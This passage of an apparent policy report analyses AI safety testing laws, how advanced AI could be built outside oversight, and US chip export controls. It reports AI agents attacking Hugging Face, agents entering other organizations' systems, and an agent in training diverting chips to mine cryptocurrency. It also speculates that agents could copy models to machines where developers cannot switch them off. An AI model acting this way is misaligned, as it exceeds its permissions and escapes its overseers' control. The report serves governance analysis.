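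But defenders don't have to wait for a public release. Under Anthropic's Project Glasswing, vetted partners used early access to Mythos to scan critical software. A law could let such partners work while the government tests a model, rather than afterwards, as under the June executive order. Early access would help a large bank more than a rural hospital, which is unlikely to be a partner and would have to wait for others to send it fixes.

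Compliance costs also favor companies that are already big. AEI argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb them much more easily than startups can. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Kapoor and Narayanan add the security concern that when thousands of applications run on one model, they all share its vulnerabilities.

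OpenAI answers in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the rules should cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. A startup far below the threshold would then pay nothing. The objection still partly applies to a challenger just reaching the frontier, because it would have to hire compliance staff before it had an incumbent's revenue. The government could lower that barrier by running the required tests at its own expense.

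### Punishing a disfavored company

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that an approval system modeled on the one for drugs would probably be used to punish politically disfavored companies. It considers the risk especially high for AI because people can use AI to create expressive content, so control over a model is partly control over speech.

The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 makes this easy to believe. The company had refused to amend its Pentagon contract to permit "all lawful use" of its technology. In March the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the department's head, Pete Hegseth, announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the Pentagon, according to War on the Rocks. Another senior Pentagon official called Amodei "a liar" on social media. EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that the Pentagon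 was punishing the company for not cooperating, in violation of the First Amendment. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The government still defends the supply chain label, which the Cato Institute notes may have cut federal agencies off from Mythos, a tool they could have used for defense.

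All of this happened without a testing law. The Center for American Progress describes the result as a de facto licensing system that Congress never explicitly authorized. When the White House asked Anthropic not to give more companies access to Mythos, it had no legal power to insist. Ball called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime" (Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*). War on the Rocks argues that the government should have followed a structured process even if its technical case was sound.

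A statute could require published criteria, written reasons and access to a court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment would not rule out licensing AI models, but that the government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. Without that definition, a company would not know when officials owed it a fair procedure.

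Procedural safeguards only partly limit abuse. An official with the power to reject a model as too dangerous can usually find a reason to do so, and a company that depends on government contracts may be afraid to sue. The objection is therefore strong against a licensing system with vague standards, but much weaker against a duty to run published tests, which gives officials no decision to abuse.

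### Leaving it to liability law

Instead of ordering tests, a government could make developers pay for the harm their models cause. A developer knows its own model best, so it could decide which tests were worth running, and officials would not have to predict every danger.

Liability works best for harms that a developer can afford to pay for. A company worth $50 billion that risks causing $500 billion in damage can lose at most $50 billion, so it has a financial reason to consider only a tenth of the harm. Victims may also be unable to prove which model an attacker used, or a court may blame the attacker instead of the developer. Liability can even discourage testing, because a developer that finds a danger has created evidence against itself. A duty to test stops developers from skipping tests for this reason.

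Liability and testing can also work together. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act would combine government testing with developer liability for unintended actions that models take against third parties. That liability would cover a case like Hugging Face's, where the injured company had no contract with the developer.

### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Supporters of licensing often point to industries that already have it. Lawfare reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for a system like the Food and Drug Administration's, in which developers would have to prove models safe before release.

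A drug company tests a medicine on patients with a particular disease, and the FDA weighs the benefits against the side effects. The company bears the burden of proof, and this is the part of drug regulation that carries over best to AI. Drug trials are a poor guide to testing AI because they estimate how often a fixed substance harms a defined group of people, whereas an AI model has countless uses, its developer keeps changing it, and attackers search for a request that defeats its safeguards. Most of a drug's risk also falls on the patient who takes it, while the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model. Drug trials often take years, by which time a frontier model is obsolete.

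The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs against detailed engineering standards, and a manufacturer needs further approval for major changes. An AI law needs a similar rule for modified models. But nobody can calculate a model's behavior from its weights the way an engineer can calculate the load a wing will bear. The FAA's experience is also a warning about letting companies test themselves. The agency delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' own staff, and congressional investigators criticized that practice after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

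The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses power reactors and stations inspectors at the plants, much as the draft SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside AI companies. But a reactor stays in one place and needs fuel that governments can track, and the regulator can order it to shut down. A regulator could not control stolen or published model weights in these ways. Advanced chips are more like nuclear fuel than models are, because they are scarce physical goods that few companies can make.

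Licensing may also be the wrong tool on its own. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* responded to Altman's 2023 proposal by arguing that licensing is inadequate, especially if it covers only efforts above a certain scale. Ho (2024) assesses disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and warns against a rush to heavy regulation. Computer scientists may propose illegal measures, and lawyers may propose technically impossible ones.

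### Who supports compulsory testing

President Trump favors what he calls "self-policing". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that in September he said the regulation AI leaders wanted would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" if strongly implemented, and that he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. But Hassett wanted drug-style approval, and the June action against Anthropic was harsher than anything a developer would face under a simple duty to test.

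In Congress, most of the pressure for binding rules comes from Democrats. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would let states go further, according to Broadband Breakfast. Several Republicans have also sponsored bills, but only one of the three most recent comprehensive proposals, the SAFE AI Act draft, has a Republican backer. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said in September that Congress can't rush AI legislation.

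OpenAI's position has changed the most. On 9 September 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress for common testing requirements, independent assessment and incident reporting, and endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had earlier declined to support. Stanciuc reports that the company had also pushed to toughen a California safety law it originally opposed. Anthropic has long favored transparency rules, stricter export controls and more government evaluation, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026). Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed the voluntary White House accord, but AP reports it is unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

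Many campaigners want more than OpenAI does. Twenty organizations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders in a letter for safety standards set by the government instead of the companies (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They also want independent evaluation before both internal and external deployment. A new group, Irreplaceable, wants to halt all frontier development, partly to give Congress time to write good laws.

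Supporters of open models mostly fear that testing rules will turn into restrictions on publishing weights. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather have academics, companies and nonprofits develop and evaluate advanced models than leave the work to a few licensed firms. OpenAI, which sells closed models but has signed an open letter supporting open weights, also says that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

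### Public opinion

Large majorities of Americans say they want compulsory safety rules. Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults in late September 2026, and 86% favored requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, according to Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. In the same poll, 47% wanted to slow the development of powerful AI and 30% to pause it. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), based on 1,690 adults in June, found that 89% favored independent review before deployment and 80% favored letting the federal government block a risky system. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on the issue, found that a smaller majority, 68%, supported a formal government review, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about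 AI?*

Polls are more informative when respondents must choose between safety and a competing goal, because it is easy to agree with a safety rule when the question mentions no drawback. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% thought developing AI safely and responsibly was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% thought the opposite. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a Gallup survey in which 80% would keep safety and security rules even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% would put speed first. Still, 69% in the Quinnipiac poll thought it important to stay ahead of China, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

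Democrats and Republicans differ more on how worried they are about AI than on whether to have rules. An AP-NORC poll found that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In Gallup's survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favored keeping the rules.

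The polls are less clear on who should do the testing. In Gallup's survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to. Verasight found that 49% would generally give the government the final say in a safety dispute, while 16% would give it to the companies. But when it asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to answer.

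## What it means to build advanced AI outside oversight

Testing laws don't work on developers that nobody knows about. Unsupervised development means building an advanced AI system that no authority can see, test or stop. Whether such a developer's work fits that definition depends on how people interpret it.

Work is unsupervised only if authorities can do none of the three things. If supervision required some authority to be able to do all three, OpenAI and Anthropic would count as unsupervised in the United States, where government testing is voluntary and Congress has not yet given any official a specific power to halt a model. "Can" refers to practice as well as law. A court could order someone to stop training a model in a rented warehouse, but only after an official learned about the warehouse. "Building" includes modifying or copying an existing model, which is much cheaper than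 training one. "Advanced" keeps the definition from covering students who build small models on their laptops. It has no fixed level, but it should cover frontier models and any other model with the dangerous abilities that security tests are designed to detect.

### What the definition leaves out

AI development in a rival state can still be supervised by that state, though people often assume otherwise. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said it had trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter model LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. According to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*, outsiders could not easily verify this because the model was not yet available to download. American officials could not inspect the work, but Chinese officials could, although China's compulsory assessments reveal little about hacking ability.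 The United States can also negotiate with China, but not with a group that nobody has identified.

Lawful open-source work is also different. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes what the organization calls the largest training run conducted in the open. The foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife donated the computing power. Anyone could follow the run live, and the team publicly predicted the model's score before pretraining was due to end on 1 December. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the project, which began at Stanford, also publishes its code, data recipes and failed experiments. The planned training compute was about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 27% of the European threshold and 2.7% of the usual American one. No law based on those thresholds would require the team to test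 its model, but officials who wanted to examine the project could easily find it.

A supervised company that breaks a rule is a third case. If it skips a test or loses control of its agents, the authorities can demand records, impose fines and send inspectors. But if it trains a model in secret and uses it only internally, that model is outside oversight even though the company is supervised.

### Six ways to build without a supervisor

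The routes differ in what a group would struggle to obtain and what an authority could notice.

| Route | Scarce input | What an authority could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Modifying an open-weight model | A capable model to start from, and specialist data | The original release, but little after the download |
| Distilling a closed model | A large number of its answers | Unusual accounts and questions, if the developer reports them |
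| Stealing weights | Access to the developer's systems | An intrusion or a large file transfer, if the developer notices and reports it |
| Renting or smuggling computing power | Advanced chips | Sales records, shipments, cloud customers and electricity use |
| Pooling computers over the internet | Willing owners of suitable chips | Recruitment and coordination, which are usually public |
| AI agents taking resources | Access to other people's machines or money | Intrusions, unexpected bills and unexplained computing loads |

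### Starting from someone else's model

The easiest way to build advanced AI outside oversight is to start by downloading an open-weight model. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open model that scored highest on an index combining many benchmarks and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world had not been significantly better.

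That measure is generous, because it counts an open model as caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5% of simulated rescorings. If the open model must have the higher central estimate, the lag grows to six months. Even six months may be too low, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the two ends of its estimate for cyber tasks, four to seven months, come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On the simulated network The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. It also warns that the result does not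 predict whether open models will match the more recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

In October, Epoch AI found using its own cyber index that a newer model, GLM-5.3, trailed by six to seven months. A model that far behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

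Someone who starts from such a model also avoids the training thresholds. Epoch AI puts the training compute of the open-weight Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below even the European threshold, yet the model scored 148 on Epoch's general index, close to GPT-5's 150. Modifying such a model can remove its refusals or add specialist knowledge, but it usually won't make the model much more capable in general, so people who do this mostly stay a few months behind the frontier.

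Distillation can narrow the gap. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account, few enough for a single account to look like a busy customer. Anthropic competes with these companies and favors stricter export controls, so it is not a neutral source. Chinese authorities can inspect the three companies, so they are not operating outside oversight. A hidden group could use the same method, but it would need a fairly good model of its own to train on the answers.

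A distilled model also doesn't acquire all the abilities of the model it copies. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in the joint AISI and CAISI cyber test but still trailed the leading American models, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. This is possibly because closed models refuse many dangerous requests, so a model trained on their answers learns little about how to carry them out.

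A thief who steals the weights avoids both the lag and the training cost, and needs only enough hardware to run the model. In a 2024 report, RAND, an American research institute, counted 38 ways to steal weights. In the best-known public case, which was simpler than most of these, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model in February 2023, and someone posted them online within about two weeks. Meta had already shared those files widely, so the leak is weak evidence of how hard it would be to steal weights from a well-guarded company today. A lack of known thefts would also be weak evidence, because a victim may not notice a theft or may keep it quiet. The thief doesn't get the developer's later improvements, so a stolen model becomes outdated.

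### Finding the computing power

A group that can rent or smuggle enough chips can train as capable a model as its money and skill allow. Huxiu reports that Marin's training run used 11 Nvidia systems, with 72 chips each, for about three months. At the same efficiency, training a model on the scale of Kimi K2.5 in that time would take about 1,700 chips, and reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take nearly 30,000. A cloud provider would almost certainly notice an order for 30,000 chips, but an order for 1,700 might look like ordinary business.

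The alternative is to pool computers that belong to many different people. Chips in a data center exchange results constantly during training. Over home internet connections, the same method would take about 5,000 years to train a model with 671 billion parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Developers therefore let each participant train a copy of the model for many steps and then send the others a compressed summary of the changes. Training this way becomes less efficient as more participants join. Epoch AI extrapolates that a run with 10,000 participants might need six times as much computation to match the performance of a centralized one.

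*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest decentralized training run to date. Participants shared their changes to the model every 30 training steps, compressed more than 146-fold. Software scored each contribution, so strangers could join without anyone vetting them. The model got 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. According to *ImportAI 449* (2026), people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024. The roughly 20 participants each used at least eight advanced Nvidia chips, rather than home computers.

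A run that did rely mostly on consumer hardware was much smaller. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributing machines trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, over 40 days.

The usual estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters in a model times the number of tokens in its training data. For Covenant-72B, that is 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The table uses this estimate for the two decentralized runs and published figures for the others.

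| Run | Organization | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | Volunteers, mostly with consumer chips | 2.6 × 10²² | About 1/19,000 |
| Covenant-72B | About 20 participants with data center chips | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 1/1,000 |
| Marin 535B (planned) | One open project | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | About 1/190 |
| Grok 4 | One company, xAI | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

Epoch AI labels the figure for Grok 4 speculative, and companies have built larger machines since that model's release in July 2025. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that SpaceX's Colossus 2 now links 550,000 advanced chips. By comparison, Covenant-72B used about 160 chips.

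Even so, some supporters describe decentralized training as almost level with the big companies. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) says independent contributors are training "frontier-scale models", which is hard to reconcile with a thousandfold gap. Epoch AI found that decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, against 5-fold for frontier training, and calculated that they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. It doubts the trends will hold, because the networks would need enormous numbers of additional chips, and it thinks decentralized training is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Growth has also been uneven. The next model from the network behind Covenant-72B, described in dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, has only 10 billion parameters.

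Pooled training is easier to observe than to stop. Covenant-72B's organizers coordinated the run on a public blockchain, let anyone join and published the weights, so an official could have watched the training and tested the result. Such a project is therefore not fully unsupervised, although a secretive group could in principle use the same methods. Stopping the run would have been harder because no single company owned the machines, and shutting down one participant would not have ended it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community training from a large company's use of several distant data centers for one run. A government can order that company to stop because it is the sole owner.

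AI agents that take resources without authorization have the shortest record. In the July 2026 incidents, agents entered other organizations' systems, which suggests that they could also take computing power there. At the turn of the year, a team linked to Alibaba had reported that an agent in training diverted some of its chips to mining cryptocurrency. Building an advanced model would be much harder, because an agent would have to control many connected chips for weeks without their owner noticing. A more plausible danger is an agent that copies an existing model onto other people's machines, where the model's developer can't switch it off.

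### Two hard cases

Suppose a university downloads a strong open-weight model and fine-tunes it on biological data to help design vaccines. The fine-tuning uses little computation, so the compute thresholds in the EU's law and the American bills would probably not apply. The resulting model might still provide more information about dangerous viruses than any model a government has tested.

The university's work is not unsupervised development under the definition, because the university has a public address, its funders can ask what it is doing, and a government can order it to stop. But nobody has to test the model. A university biosafety committee may not help, because such committees usually review work with organisms rather than software. A government could fix this by requiring certain biological models to be registered or tested, without restricting the university's chips. If the university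 then published its modified weights, though, other people could continue the work where nobody could see it.

In the second case, an American company rents chips in another country to avoid a review at home. That motive doesn't determine whether the work is supervised. If the host country has an agency that can inspect the data center and find out what the company is training, the work is supervised, though perhaps by a lax agency. The work is unsupervised if the host has no such agency, the cloud provider doesn't know what its customer is doing, and American officials know nothing about the project.

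American courts could still order the company to stop if they found out, since its headquarters are within their jurisdiction. Requiring cloud providers to identify large customers would therefore help more than a new penalty. A law requiring testing before release would also cover the model if the company sold it in the United States, but not if the company only used the model internally abroad.

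### Who counts as an overseer

Public agencies count as overseers, and so do private bodies appointed by law, such as the licensed verification organizations in the FRONTIER Act. A developer's own safety team does not, nor does an outside evaluator whom the developer invites and can dismiss. A cloud provider is not an overseer either, but it can give an agency the information it needs. AISI is harder to classify because it is a public body, but it can see and test closed models only while their developers consent, and it can't order anyone to stop.

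Under these distinctions, a censor in a dictatorship counts as an overseer, while thousands of independent scientists watching a public training run do not. Critics therefore fear that "unsupervised" will come to mean "without official approval", and that officials will treat independence as suspicious. David Siegel, the chairman of Open Athena, argues that "the frontier of AI shouldn't be built inside a black box". In his view, a closed company with a government inspector may be less accountable than a project whose every experiment is public.

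Independent work can also improve security. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, says this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than an organization such as a hospital can.

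The definition partly addresses the critics' complaint. It counts work as unsupervised only if no authority could find and stop it, regardless of whether anyone approved it, so a public project like Marin is not unsupervised merely because it needs no license. The definition also covers only advanced systems, which few independent researchers build.

But open weights give the critics' fear a real basis. Once a developer publishes a capable model, officials can't know who is modifying it, so a government determined to end all unsupervised development would have to restrict publication. That would limit developers who had worked entirely in public because of what strangers might do later. Officials could reduce this conflict by naming the abilities that concern them, such as breaking into well-defended networks, instead of treating every capable model outside their view as a threat.

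## Controls on chips and rented computing power

A government that can't find an unsupervised developer can still try to keep it from getting what it needs, usually starting with chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues gave the standard reasons in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024): computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and few companies supply it. A large cluster fills a building and draws a lot of electricity. A seller can refuse to supply chips, and a buyer can't copy them like files. Officials can count chips and set a limit. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits.

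Chip controls work less well against projects that need little hardware, such as modifying an open-weight model. They also do nothing about chips that a group already owns.

### An export license, step by step

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency in the Commerce Department, issues the licenses. Suppose that in December 2026 an American company wants to sell 2,000 Nvidia H200 chips to a Malaysian-owned data center in Malaysia.

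The seller first classifies the chip. BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Chips usually work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length roughly cancels out that advantage. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) explains that a TPP of 4,800 or more puts a chip in the most tightly controlled class. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also belongs there if it has at least 5.92 TPP per square millimeter. Without this density test, a manufacturer could replace one listed chip with several small unlisted ones.

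The license requirement also depends on the destination. Sales of advanced chips to China have needed a license since 2022, and sales to Malaysia have needed one since 19 November 2026. The destination would not trigger the requirement for a sale to Germany. Nor would it for a sale to an American company's data center in Malaysia, as long as the seller reported such sales to BIS every month.

The seller also has to check whether the buyer is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods. It must also find out where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered, because the chip rules treat a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary as Chinese.

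Then the seller has to find out how the buyer will use the chips. For a data center, two tests apply anywhere outside the United States. The seller needs a license if it knows that the center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It also needs one, under a 2023 rule as BIS now interprets it, if such a company will be the main remote user, with over half of the center's computing power. The two tests catch different customers:

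| H200 chips in the data center | Chips rented to one Chinese company | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half the center? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 800 (12.7 million TPP) | Yes | No |
| 600 | 600 (9.5 million TPP) | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 700 (11.1 million TPP) | No | No |

If the sale needs a license, the seller applies to BIS. For some sales BIS starts from a presumption of denial, so the seller has to show why its case is an exception. For Malaysia, BIS decides case by case. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS considers American national security, the quality of Malaysia's own export controls and how well Malaysia cooperates on enforcement.

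The buyer's obligations continue after delivery. American officials may visit to check that the chips are still there. If the data center later begins renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its own license, even if the data center's owner had no part in the original sale.

### From the first controls to the H200 sales

BIS issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The limit on chips depended partly on how quickly a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023, BIS dropped that criterion and added the density test. It also began requiring a license to ship chips to other countries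 if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much more ambitious. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the chip controls and added a control on certain model weights. The rule required licenses worldwide, with generous exceptions for close allies, and capped sales to countries that were neither close allies nor adversaries. According to TechRepublic's *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs*, an approved operator could buy the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years for use in those countries. Buyers without approval could get the equivalent of 50,000 per country, and a government could double its allotment by signing an agreement with the United States.

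These caps would not have kept frontier training out of a middle-tier country. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, 50,000 chips of the H100 class, the model before the H200, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. The rule did more to influence where the biggest companies built. According to a copy of the regulation at CustomsMobile, the most trusted operators from allied countries could place no more than a quarter of their AI computing power outside those countries. They also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described a further aim of stopping countries of concern from using chips abroad to train advanced systems, while allowing ordinary uses such as banking.

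In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS instead issued guidance on warning signs of diversion, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule's caps stayed in the published regulations until BIS removed them in November 2026. BIS also removed a 2024 program that let preapproved data centers get chips faster. Export Compliance Daily (2024) had reported that the program might require operators to give detailed information about their customers and would require host countries to give security assurances.

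US policy on chip sales to China has changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip designed to stay just under the limits then in force. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese buyers. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. According to Compute Law Blog, these are chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 is well below the TPP limit, and AMD's MI325X, at 20,919, is just below it. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, is far above it.

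The Federal Register sets out the conditions of the January rule. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An outside laboratory had to test the chips before export. The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers so that banned organizations could not use the chips remotely, though American officials would find this screening hard to verify inside China.

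The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, Lau and colleagues report. Tencent was to get 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, and the Pentagon now classes both as Chinese military companies. Neither chipmaker had shipped any of these chips by May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending the H200 to China. The approvals therefore show much about what the government was willing to allow, but they can't be counted as computing power that China received.

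### Renting instead of buying

These rules restricted where chips could go, but Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of importers of advanced American chips as the controls on China tightened. Many of the new data centers there sold computing power to China.

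BIS released an interim rule against this practice, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The 12-million-TPP test comes from this rule. According to the National Law Review, 758 H100 or H200 chips, 334 B200s, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks exceed the threshold.

That is a low limit for training. At the threshold, a customer's chips can perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If they run at 40% of that speed, 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years, and training a model on the scale of Kimi K2.5 would take a little over seven months. A company below the threshold could therefore still train a good model, though slowly, or fine-tune an existing one in much less time.

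The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share work as a single system, so a provider can't avoid the limit just by dividing a large order among its own buildings. A Chinese developer might still rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated providers and use each set for a separate experiment. If it connected the sets for one training run, the data centers might count as linked, but the providers might not know about each other.

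Sellers must now learn about their customers' customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by avoiding questions. If a data center operator won't say who its customers are, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule can also apply when a non-Chinese renter trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

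Computing power used only to recommend products or content to users is exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese shopping site can therefore keep renting chips to rank its products, but not to run a chatbot. Someone would have to monitor the chips to make sure their use didn't change.

Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. BIS claims authority over advanced chips made with American technology wherever they are, so it can threaten even operators that never signed an American contract. It can also cut off an operator's future supply of chips.

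The rule has a questionable legal basis. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power as a service was not subject to its regulations, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed new legislation. The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law (WilmerHale, 2026, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*). BIS can reply that it is regulating a change in how someone uses the hardware, and the hardware is clearly within its authority. A court would have to decide whether taking on a new customer counts as a "transfer" of chips if the chips stay where they are.

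It is harder to defend BIS's new claim that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered a Chinese company that used most of a data center remotely. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions "significant but contestable".

The rule is also unusual because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS must still interpret and enforce the rule, and can revise it after comments close on 19 January 2027.

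The rule restricts companies by where they are headquartered, not by whether they are supervised, so it covers a large Chinese developer that Chinese officials can inspect at any time. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists Haiti, Iraq and Lebanon among the restricted countries. A secretive group based in Europe could rent 5,000 chips without triggering the 12-million-TPP test, as long as it didn't train models for companies from restricted countries or supply models to them. Customer checks might still make the group easier to find, because the provider would have to ask who owned it.

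### The provisions in the defense bill

Congress passes a defense authorization bill every year, so lawmakers often attach other measures to it. In November 2026 they circulated text from four chip bills for possible inclusion.

The four bills are the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the BLADE Act. The AI OVERWATCH Act, in its updated form, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China and giving Chinese companies remote access to them. BIS could not relax that ban by changing its licensing policy, as it did with the controls on the H200. A statute on remote access would also remove much of the legal doubt about the November rule. The Chip Security Act would require a way to tell which country an exported chip is in. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on equipment for making chips, including ASML's machines.

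Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the first three measures to the final package on 3 December. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and the bills had changed little. Eastland does not list BLADE among the measures they cleared. As of 4 December the package had not been released and neither chamber had passed it, but the three measures were likely to become law. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had gotten another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defense bill.

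### How officials enforce the rules

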